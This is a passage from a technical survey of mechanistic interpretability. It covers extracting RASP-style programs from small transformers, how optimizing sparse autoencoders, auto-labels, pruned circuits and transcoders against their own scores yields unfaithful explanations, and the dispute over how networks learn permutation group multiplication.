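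Their language, D-RASP, is a version of RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 so that its operations would match those of a transformer. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token and the position number at each place in the input. It has four operations:

- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions, as an attention head does when it compares queries with keys. A matrix determines the score for each combination of values.
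- `aggregate` turns the scores into weights and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

The translation is exact only if *layer normalization* is linear. This step subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation:

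(x − mean) / (standard deviation) × γ + β

The standard deviation depends on everything in the residual stream at once, so a program can't treat the contributions of different components separately. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with multiplication by a constant:

(x − mean) × γ′ + β

If the standard deviation is 2.0 on one input and 2.1 on another, dividing by 2.05 on both gives results within about 2.5 per cent of the exact ones. If it is 1 on short inputs and 3 on long ones, no single constant is close to both. The researchers fit the constants to each network and check whether its predictions stay about the same. Earlier work had shown that language models perform almost as well without the division after some fine-tuning.

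In the program, every path through the network becomes a separate variable. The program for a one-layer network with one head needs four `select` lines, because the query and the key can each depend on the token or the position. It also needs two `aggregate` lines, one to collect tokens and one to collect positions.

The number of variables grows quickly with depth because each head makes a new version of every existing variable, and a separate MLP function for each variable doubles the total. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by 10, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Since `select` compares variables in pairs, the program grows even faster, from 56 lines for one layer to 16,201,616 for four.

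### Pruning 16 million lines

The researchers never write out the full program. They first remove connections between whole components, then paths through the remaining components, and finally individual `select` lines. At each stage they train a gate for every connection, penalizing both kept connections and changes to the network's output probabilities. They replace removed inputs with constants, as in optimal ablation.

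They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with *primitives* from a library. One primitive for `select` is `k==q`, which looks for a key equal to the query. One for `element_wise_op` keeps only the largest entry in a list. If no primitive works, they push the entries of a matrix towards zero or whole numbers, or inspect what an MLP does to sample inputs.

A program counts as a success if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, it gives the same top prediction as the network at every scored position. This test is strict for long outputs. If a program matched each of 50 tokens with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, it would match only 61 per cent of whole outputs. To reach 90 per cent, it would have to match about 99.8 per cent of tokens.

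But the rule ignores how confident the network is, and it allows mismatches on up to a tenth of inputs. A program could therefore pass while missing a rare behaviour, such as leaving strings with `admin` open. Huang and colleagues choose the shortest program that passes and say they set the threshold by common sense.

### Results by task

The researchers trained transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The training inputs were up to 50 long, and the test inputs up to 150. Here are some results for the algorithmic tasks.

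| Task | Correct at lengths up to 50 | Correct at lengths 101 to 150 | Program extracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the most frequent character | 100% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Sorting numbers | 97.8% | 100% | Yes |
| Counting from one number to another, first network | 100% | 99.3% | Yes |
| The same task, second network | 100% | 0% | No |
| Copying a list without repeats, first network | 100% | 99.1% | Yes |
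| The same task, second network | 100% | 0% | No |
| Deciding whether the number of 1s is even | 93.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Adding binary numbers | 50% | 0% | No |

For eight of the algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized to longer inputs, and the method extracted programs from those networks. It extracted none for the other three tasks. For the formal languages, the method succeeded on 9 of the 14 networks that generalized and on none of the 3 that didn't.

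The programs are often very short. For finding the most frequent character, the 56-line and 16-million-line translations both shrank to the same three lines, which calculate each character's share of the string and use the shares as scores.

The program for copying a list without repeats has six lines. Leaving out the special treatment of the markers that separate parts of the input, it looks like this:

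```
s1 = select(k=pos, q=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(k=a1, q=token, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
scores = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(scores + bias)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 14. The first two lines store the previous token at each position, so the position of the 23 stores 14. The next two lines look for a position that stores the current token, 14, and retrieve the token there, which is 23. The program writes 23 next. At the end of the list, the bias makes it write an end marker.

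This program also helps explain why repeats are difficult. In the list 14, 23, 14, 6, two tokens follow a 14, so the program would give 23 and 6 equal scores. A trained network needs another method for such lists. Some networks learned one that works as long as no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, but the researchers found no network that could copy lists longer than 100 tokens when repeats were unrestricted.

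Most operations in the extracted programs don't have such simple names. Primitives replaced 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. For the rest, a person has to interpret a matrix or a function.

One such program has four lines and checks brackets nested up to four deep. It first calculates the shares of start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets in the text so far. An MLP operation without a name then decides which tokens may follow. By looking at sample inputs, the researchers found that it allows another opening bracket when

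(share of opening brackets) − (share of closing brackets) < 4 × (share of start markers)

The text always has one start marker, so the marker's share of the tokens gives the text's length. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the text has five tokens including the marker. The left side is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the program allows another opening bracket.

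The line count leaves out what is inside the matrices and functions. The sorting program has a matrix that compares about 150 numbers with each other, so one line contains more than 22,000 entries. A reader can summarise them by saying that the program favours the smallest number larger than the current one, but the reader supplies this summary. The length of the program, like any description length, also depends on what counts as a single step in the language.

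### Why generalization matters

Earlier researchers conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program, and Huang and colleagues' results support this. A program line such as "look at the previous position" works at any input length. A network could instead handle short inputs with many special cases that fail on longer ones, and then there would be no short program to find.

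Some programs may fail to match a network simply because a short program can't reproduce erratic mistakes. The researchers compare programs with networks on lengths of up to 150, where the networks that don't generalize make many mistakes. To test this explanation, they took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and tried to match only their behaviour at those lengths. Three could then do without normal layer normalization and most of their connections. The other three still couldn't, and almost none of their outputs matched when the researchers used linear layer normalization. Erratic behaviour therefore explains some of the failures but not all.

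The networks that generalize are also simpler, even without the assumption about layer normalization. When the researchers left layer normalization unchanged, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. Networks can become simpler very late in training. At one point in training, a network learning to copy lists was right on 99.9 per cent of short inputs and 81 per cent of the longest, but the method couldn't extract a program until training had finished.

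The method can fail on networks that generalize. Five networks for formal languages were perfect at every tested length, but the method failed on them because they depended on standard layer normalization. One of the five checked brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked on the networks for depths of two, four and twelve. In another experiment, the method extracted programs from at least three networks that didn't generalize.

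Huang and colleagues regard a failed extraction from a network that doesn't generalize as a scientific finding about the network. This is reasonable for the networks as a group, because success closely follows generalization. For any single network, though, a failure could mean either that no short program exists or that the method missed it.

### What a match proves

Even a program that matches a network on every possible input may use a different mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) demonstrate this with six algorithms they wrote to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two count the numbers to find duplicates. All six give the same answers, so testing outputs could not reveal which one a network uses.

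They built transformers that implement each algorithm, made 100 variants of each, and compared the networks' internal activations using a score called *congruity*. The score is near 1 if two networks' activations are as similar to each other as they are to those of variants that use the same algorithm, and near 0 if they are clearly less similar. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Comparing activations can therefore distinguish algorithms that produce the same outputs.

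A program derived from a network's weights is more constrained than one fitted to its outputs. In D-RASP, every line of the exact translation corresponds to a path in the network, and pruning can only remove paths. It would be hard for such a method to produce a program that counts from a network that sorts.

But pruning and simplification also involve fitting. Huang and colleagues train the gates, the constants that replace removed inputs and the constants for layer normalization so that the outputs match. They also train new single-input MLPs to replace the originals. These new parts could compensate for something the pruning removed, and the 90 per cent rule doesn't check for this because it compares only outputs. A program could also leave out backup parts that would take over if the main ones failed.

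Some evidence suggests that the programs reflect the networks. The researchers trained ten networks from different random seeds to find the most frequent character. Pruning left seven different circuits, but all ten networks gave the same program, because a program doesn't specify which layer or head does each step. For 10 of 21 networks, varying the strength of the pruning penalty did not change the program.

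The method also finds different programs for two networks that learned the same task, copying lists in which single tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens don't. One program combines tokens into groups of three with an MLP operation, while the other uses only `select` and `aggregate`. A method that looked only for the shortest program for the task would be less likely to find both. Interchange interventions on variables such as `a1` would be a stronger test of whether each program matches its network's computation.

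### How far this reaches in language models

Huang and colleagues haven't applied their method to language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple program, because its training data include grammar, facts about the world and much else. They find it more plausible that it contains small programs for particular tasks. The best evidence for this is that language models have induction heads, which do essentially what the copying program does. The method would need changes to work on most current language models, because they encode positions differently from GPT-2.

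Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested rules for single weights in an ordinary language model and found that very few weights had a reliable rule. Transformer Programs can classify texts, but researchers have to train them from scratch for that purpose.

Sun and Toneva compare the mechanisms of language models without writing out a program. On the John-and-Mary task, they tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They made variants of a model by changing components outside the circuit that earlier researchers had found. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

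If the comparison is reliable, researchers could extract a program from a small model and apply it to a larger one with the same mechanism. But two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. Researchers would also need to know which components belong to the circuit, and they would still have to extract the program from the small model.

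## What happens when explanations are optimized against their own scores

The methods that extract programs, train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and prune circuits all search many possible explanations for one with a good score. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A score may therefore track understanding well among explanations that people found without using the score, but stop tracking understanding once a search maximises the score.

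Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate explanations of a network. For 990 of them, the score accurately measures how well they describe the mechanism, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 90. The other 10 score 99 because of a flaw in the test, even though they describe nothing. About 120 candidates score above 80, and 110 of those describe the mechanism well. A score above 80 is therefore good evidence that an explanation is accurate, if the researcher chose it for reasons other than its score. But a search for the highest score always returns one of the 10 that describe nothing.

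### Sparsity and missing features

SAE training typically minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on how active the features are. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that this penalty distorts features when concepts form a hierarchy. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with a feature for each concept should activate both features on "short". But it can lower the penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and switching off the "starts with S" feature on that word. They call this *feature absorption*.

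Suppose 500 of 10,000 tokens start with S, 20 of those are "short", and each active feature has an activation of 1.

| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on the 480 other S words | 480 | 480 |
| Activity on the 20 occurrences of "short" | 40 | 20 |
| Total activity | 520 | 500 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The combined direction is longer than either original direction. If the SAE had to keep every direction at length 1, the "short" feature would need an activation of √2, or 1.41, and the total would be 508, still less than 520. Chanin and colleagues also prove that partial absorption lowers the penalty. If the S feature's activation on "short" falls from 1 to 1 − δ, the penalty for each occurrence is 2 − δ instead of 2, so training pushes towards complete absorption. Minimising L0 has the same effect, as in the earlier example of an SAE that learned one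 feature for birds and another for all other animals.

A real case occurs in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when active with what share of S words it detects, is 0.81. But on "short" it is inactive, and feature 1085 is active instead. Feature 1085 has only about a fifth as large a component in the S direction, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 on "short" greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but the ablation had no significant effect when the S direction was first removed from the feature.

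Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over. It also covers only first letters, which are easy to check, but someone using a feature to monitor for deception wouldn't have a list of every case in which it should be active.

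An SAE can also be too sparse to learn the correct features. Suppose a third of inputs contain only concept A, a third only concept B and a third both, and the two concepts' directions are at right angles. If an SAE has the correct features but can use only one per input, it misses one concept whenever both occur, and its average squared error is 0.33. Tilting each feature 22.5 degrees towards the other raises the error from 0 to 0.15 on inputs with one concept but lowers it from 1 to 0.29 on inputs with both. The average drops to 0.20, but each feature now mixes the two concepts.

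*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score better by learning the wrong features. The experiment used artificial activations made from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 (the average number of active features) of 5 learned mixed features and had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers using the usual plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct SAE. Starting from the correct features doesn't help, because training moves away from them when L0 is too low. Features that rarely occur together cause a similar problem, so a learned feature for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

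Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested how well small sets of features recognised labelled concepts. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. Because many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. But in the study of first letters, single features were cleanest at an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer, so the best L0 seems to depend on the test. It may also differ between features, since at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

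### Labels that fit too many features

A large SAE has too many features for people to label by hand, so language models usually do it:

1. Researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active.
2. A language model reads these texts and writes a short description.
3. A language model receives only the description and some new texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature.
4. The share of correct predictions is the description's *detection score*.

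*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses this method to test a transformer in which only a few neurons are active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons and classified 20 new texts for each, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The sparse network scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense network with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense network of the same width.

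The score depends heavily on the choice of texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) got much lower scores with random texts alone than when they included the texts that activated a feature most, although SAE features still did better than the alternatives.

A test like the one above can also miss errors in both directions. If a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra, the label "plural nouns" is too broad, but it still gets 19 of 20 texts right if only one of the 10 silent texts contains a plural noun. In the absorption example, the label "starts with S" wrongly implies that the feature is active on "short". That word makes up 0.2 per cent of tokens, so 10 randomly chosen silent tokens have only about a 2 per cent chance of including it.

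A label can also describe a feature correctly without distinguishing it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed labels that human experts had written for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits, but the average label provides 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

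Detection scores can't show that different features share a label, because they depend only on the label and on when the feature is active. Two features with the same label that are active on the same texts get the same score, even if they are in different layers and do different things. A search for high scores may therefore favour general labels over specific ones.

McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, in which a language model uses a feature's label to pick which of two texts activates that feature. One text activates only that feature, and the other activates only a similar one. If the label "plural nouns" fits both features, it scores about 0.5. With 8 similar features and 4 pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much work as a single detection score.

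The 82.1 per cent figure isn't evidence of Goodhart's law by itself, because people wrote these labels without trying to maximise a detection score. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often but didn't measure this. The count also excludes the notes that experts added to 70 of the features, such as "algebra contexts", which would distinguish some of them. Some shared labels may be appropriate if the network represents the same concept in several layers.

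A more basic problem is that explanations can score highly even when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights get scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained transformers. McCann also cites *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) as showing that random baselines match trained SAEs on these scores.

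Even a network with random weights gives different activations to different tokens, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on every "the". The label "the word 'the'" is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned to compute. A detection score measures how easy a feature is to describe, which is only part of what researchers want to know.

### Circuits that pruning creates

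Searches for small circuits have similar loopholes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers with small models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up, as the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss on two of three tasks. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found four signs that they didn't match what the models were doing.

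- *Nonsense tasks.* Drori pruned a model to predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". About 30 nodes were enough to give the right answer a probability of around 95 per cent. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- *Missing attention.* In the full model, one attention head looks back from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word. This works only because the remaining value nodes are almost inactive on words other than names.
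- *Changed roles.* One node is active on male names in the full model but responds to female names, with a negative activation, in the circuit.
- *Different rules.* In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts with one male and one female name, where "use the opposite gender to the second name" works just as well. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, and many of those found only the second rule. That rule fails when both names have the same gender, but the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on such prompts.

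Pruning can create a behaviour by removing the nodes that cancel it out. Suppose that after a female name, 50 nodes each add 0.1 to the score for "when" and another 50 each subtract 0.1. These effects sum to zero in the full network, but a circuit that keeps only the first 50 nodes raises the score for "when" by 5 points.

Layer normalization can also help a circuit by amplifying the signals that remain after pruning. If a useful signal has size 0.1 and the activations as a whole have size 1, the signal is still 0.1 after rescaling. If pruning reduces the size of the activations to 0.2, the same signal becomes 0.5. When Drori kept the scaling from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This change made them generalize better in one model but worse in another.

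Drori blames the pruning method and doesn't conclude that training with sparse weights is a mistake. Zero ablation may also be part of the problem. Drori chose it over the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues because it gave smaller circuits, but later acknowledged that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Goodhart's law thus affected the choice of method as well as the choice of circuit. A commenter who seems to be from the original team was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite, but thought the evidence that nodes change roles was very clear.

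Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem there and suggested using adversarial ablations for circuits too. In the 100-node example, a search for the most damaging way to ablate the nodes outside the circuit would keep the 50 that subtract from the score, and the circuit would fail. The search has to use the same ablation for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

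### Transcoders that skip steps

Transcoders can also produce the right outputs through a different computation from the original model's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, gives a simple example. The model computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder normally learns two features for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values.

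Olah then made 5 per cent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that produced all three outputs at once for this input. Using one active feature instead of three lowered the sparsity penalty, even though the original model does not treat that input specially.

The extra feature makes each output depend on all three inputs, whereas the original model's first output depends only on the first input. Olah therefore penalized differences between the transcoder and the original model in how their outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, and the extra feature disappeared. But transcoders can partly evade this penalty with features that are barely active but respond steeply to changes.

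*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper, studies the type of transcoder behind Anthropic's attribution graphs, whose features can write to several later layers. The researchers built a two-layer network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

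- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks it.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the features each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected pairs that were equal. A reader of this explanation would conclude that the network looks up the answer in one step. Transcoders trained separately for each layer did recover the second step.

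The training objective rewards the shortcut because it penalizes a feature much less for writing to another layer than it penalizes adding a separate active feature. In a common version, the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's outputs joined into one vector. A feature that writes with length 1 to one layer has a penalty of 1. Writing equally to a second layer raises the penalty to √2, or about 1.41, while using a separate feature for that layer would raise the total to 2.

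The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer version suggested pure memorisation, while the ordinary version suggested a general mechanism for lists of verbs, with a memorised correction. Changing the verb features made the model write "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which supports the second explanation. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the intermediate steps could be artefacts of the ordinary transcoders.

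One reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two networks could multiply any numbers correctly by different methods. Both positions are reasonable, depending on what the explanation is for. Correct predictions are enough for forecasting outputs, but telling whether a model reasons or recites memorized answers requires knowing its method.

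### Tests that the search hasn't seen

Researchers can make these loopholes harder to exploit by testing explanations with checks that weren't used to find them. Each check catches some of the failures above and misses others.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New texts of the same kind | Labels and rules that fit only the texts used to find them | Shared labels, and rules that fail only on other kinds of text |
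| A different score | SAEs with a low error but mixed features | Loopholes that both scores share |
| Predictions on unusual inputs | Circuits that follow a different rule from the network | Different steps that give the same outputs |
| Networks with known mechanisms | Absorbed features and skipped steps | Problems that arise only in larger networks |
| Random networks and nonsense tasks | Scores that don't depend on what the network learned | Errors in explanations that beat the control |

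A held-out score loses its value if researchers keep using it to choose between explanations. Suppose a useless explanation has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test. If researchers try 50 independent variants, all useless, they have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes, which they could then report. They therefore need to report how many they tried, or keep a final test that they use only once.

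Predictions on unusual inputs are most informative when two explanations disagree about them. Drori's prompts with two names of the same gender immediately distinguished the two pronoun rules, which no number of opposite-gender prompts could have done. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit passed a test of this kind by predicting mistakes that the unpruned network made. But the cross-layer transcoder was right on all 16 possible inputs to the Boolean network, so researchers could expose its flaw only by intervening between the layers or already knowing the mechanism.

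Explanations are easiest to check against a known mechanism, and such checks revealed the mixed features and the skipped step. But a lookup table is unusually easy to learn for a Boolean network with 16 inputs, and may be impractical for a network with many more possible inputs. A toy result shows that an objective can reward the wrong explanation, but researchers don't yet know how often this happens in practice.

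Random networks and nonsense tasks show how high an explanation can score when there is nothing to find. An explanation that scores no better than such a control has little evidence behind it, although it could still be correct. Scoring better than the control doesn't establish that an explanation is correct. For example, the real pronoun task needed only a third as many nodes as the nonsense task, but a circuit for it left out the attention pattern that the full model used.

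## Choosing between explanations when the standards disagree

Researchers who apply several checks may end up with more than one explanation, each better by some standards than by others. In the best-documented case, two research groups studied small networks that had learned to combine permutations and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model.

There are 120 ways to rearrange five items, called permutations. Given two permutations, each network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 permutations, combined in this way, form the group S5. The networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

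### Matrices or cosets

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) claimed that the networks multiply matrices. A *representation* assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer.

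In the main network, most of the work used 4 × 4 matrices. With these, an answer's score is the number of items it sends to the same place as the combined permutation does, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4 and every other answer at most 2, because two different permutations of five items agree on at most three.

Scores of this kind, plus a simpler one for whether a permutation is odd or even, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden activity that carried the 4 × 4 product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55 nats, which is worse than random guessing.

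Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the odd-or-even part, where each matrix is a single number. They claimed instead that neurons respond to *cosets*, which here are sets of permutations that share a property, such as sending a particular item to a particular place.

Suppose a neuron checks whether the combined permutation moves the item in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves the item to a middle place and adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input, depending on the place. The second permutation moves the item in some middle place to place 1 and adds the opposite of that place's number. If the first moves the item from 5 to 2 and the second moves the item in 2 to 1, the inputs are −2 and +2, which cancel, so the answer is yes. If the second instead moves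 the item in 4 to 1, it adds −2 and the total is −4. ReLU turns −4 into 0, the same output as for a yes, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks are enough to identify any permutation.

In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left the accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues also reasoned that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, since −4 would then count as 4. With this replacement, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

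The outputs can't show which explanation is right, because the two explanations' scores differ only by a constant. Counting the place-to-place checks that give a yes for both the combined permutation and a possible answer gives the number of items that both permutations send to the same place, which is the matrix score plus 1. Stander and colleagues make a similar point about the first group's evidence.

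### What a proof settled

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that most of Stander and colleagues' interventions couldn't settle the question either. They repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups that could form useful cosets, so the coset account can't be true of these networks. Yet every intervention, including the switch to the absolute value, changed performance in the same direction as before.

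They then analysed 100 networks trained on S5 using compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum of 0 per cent for every network. They report no useful guarantee from the matrix account either, and they object that it doesn't specify how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

Their own account combines the two. The 4 × 4 matrices rearrange a set of five evenly spaced vectors, and the network has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. For the input weights of a single neuron, this is equivalent to both groups' observations being correct. The earlier accounts left out how the neurons work together.

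This account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, and the calculation took about a third as long as checking every input. It also explained why networks learn one of S5's two representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common one needs only 5 vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 vectors and at least 100 neurons.

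The guarantee was 0 per cent for about half of the networks, and many of these did not match the explanation. But Wu and colleagues warn that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because researchers have to decide how to turn an informal account into a proof and may do it badly. The test therefore supports the new account where the guarantee is high, but it doesn't refute the coset account.

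Later theory supports one point on which the matrix account and the combined account agree. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single representation. The proof is for neurons that square their input, so it doesn't show how the ReLU networks in the dispute combine their neurons.

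### Explanatory virtues

In response, Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed a framework that lists *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from several philosophical accounts of science and give formulas for most of them. In this table, E is the explanation, x is the data it was fitted to, and P(x | E) is the probability of the data under E.

| Virtue | Meaning | Formula |
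|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the data already collected | P(x | E) |
| Precision | Makes definite predictions | Expected log P(x | E), if E is true |
| Unification | Connects separate observations | Precision minus what E predicts about each observation alone |
| Simplicity | Posits few entities, takes few bits to state, or comes from a short program | A count or a length |
| Fruitfulness | Fits data collected later | P(new data | E) |
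| Hard-to-varyness | Gets worse with any small edit | E is a local maximum of log P(x | E) − complexity |

Precision doesn't depend on what the network does. An explanation that gives single and double quotation marks a probability of 50 per cent each has a precision of −1 bit per string. One that gives double marks 90 per cent has a precision of −0.47 bits, even if the network always uses single marks and the explanation is therefore very inaccurate.

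As an example of unification, suppose an explanation implies that two neurons always have the same sign but doesn't specify which. Under this explanation, each neuron has a 1/2 chance of being positive, and the chance that both are positive is also 1/2. If the neurons were independent, the chance that both are positive would be 1/4. The unification is log2(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit.

Hard-to-varyness is closely related to description length. If complexity is the explanation's length in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, the quantity in the last row is the negative of the two-part code's length. An explanation is then hard to vary if no small edit shortens the code. The one-sentence rule for closing strings passes this test on 100 strings but fails on 100,000. A hard-to-vary explanation is only a local maximum, so it can be far from the best one. The 107-bit account of Hilton's Boolean circuit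 was hard to improve by small steps, although a 23-bit account existed.

### Rating the methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to rate four methods by what each method rewards, not by how good any particular explanation is.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering similar inputs or activations | Makes testable predictions, and the number of clusters sets its simplicity | Gives no causal steps and usually isn't very accurate |
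| Sparse autoencoders | Researchers test them on new data, and one dictionary covers many activations | Easy to vary, because some features hardly affect the output |
| Circuit analysis | Researchers can test the steps by intervening | Rarely connects one circuit to another or appeals to general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy, precision and simplicity together | Nobody knows how to scale them to much larger models |

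They consider compact proofs especially promising, but the high rating for accuracy and simplicity is open to question. Compact proofs measure simplicity by computing time, which isn't one of the framework's three measures, and accuracy by how much of the network's performance an explanation can guarantee. In the permutation networks, the coset account correctly described nearly every neuron, yet it scored 0 per cent, the same as an account with nothing right. Jaburi also helped to develop compact proofs, so an independent rating would be useful.

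### Four ways to decide

A list of virtues doesn't tell us which explanation to choose when the virtues conflict. Suppose researchers have three explanations of one network, with these invented scores out of 100.

| Explanation | Outputs matched | Internal steps matched | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 95 |
| Q | 99 | 40 | 80 |
| R | 96 | 90 | 30 |

They could decide between them in at least four ways:

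- *A weighted sum.* With equal weights, the averages are 85 for P, 73 for Q and 72 for R, so P wins.
- *A floor on one virtue.* If an explanation must match at least 95 per cent of outputs, P is out. Q wins because it is simpler than R.
- *A Pareto frontier.* No explanation is at least as good as another on every score, so all three stay and there is no winner.
- *The purpose at hand.* Someone who wants to edit the network needs the right internal steps, so R comes first, then P, then Q.

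The weighted sum depends on how the scores are scaled, even though it looks like the most objective method. Suppose a trivial rule already matches 88 per cent of outputs, and the researchers count that as zero. The scores for outputs become 17, 92 and 67, and the averages become 61, 71 and 62. Q now has the highest average, although the explanations have not changed.

The choice of explanation depends on where researchers set the floor. At 90 per cent, P would qualify, and researchers would choose it because it is simpler. But a floor is appropriate when falling short on one virtue makes an explanation useless whatever its other merits. For example, an invalid proof that a network is safe has no value, however easy it is to read.

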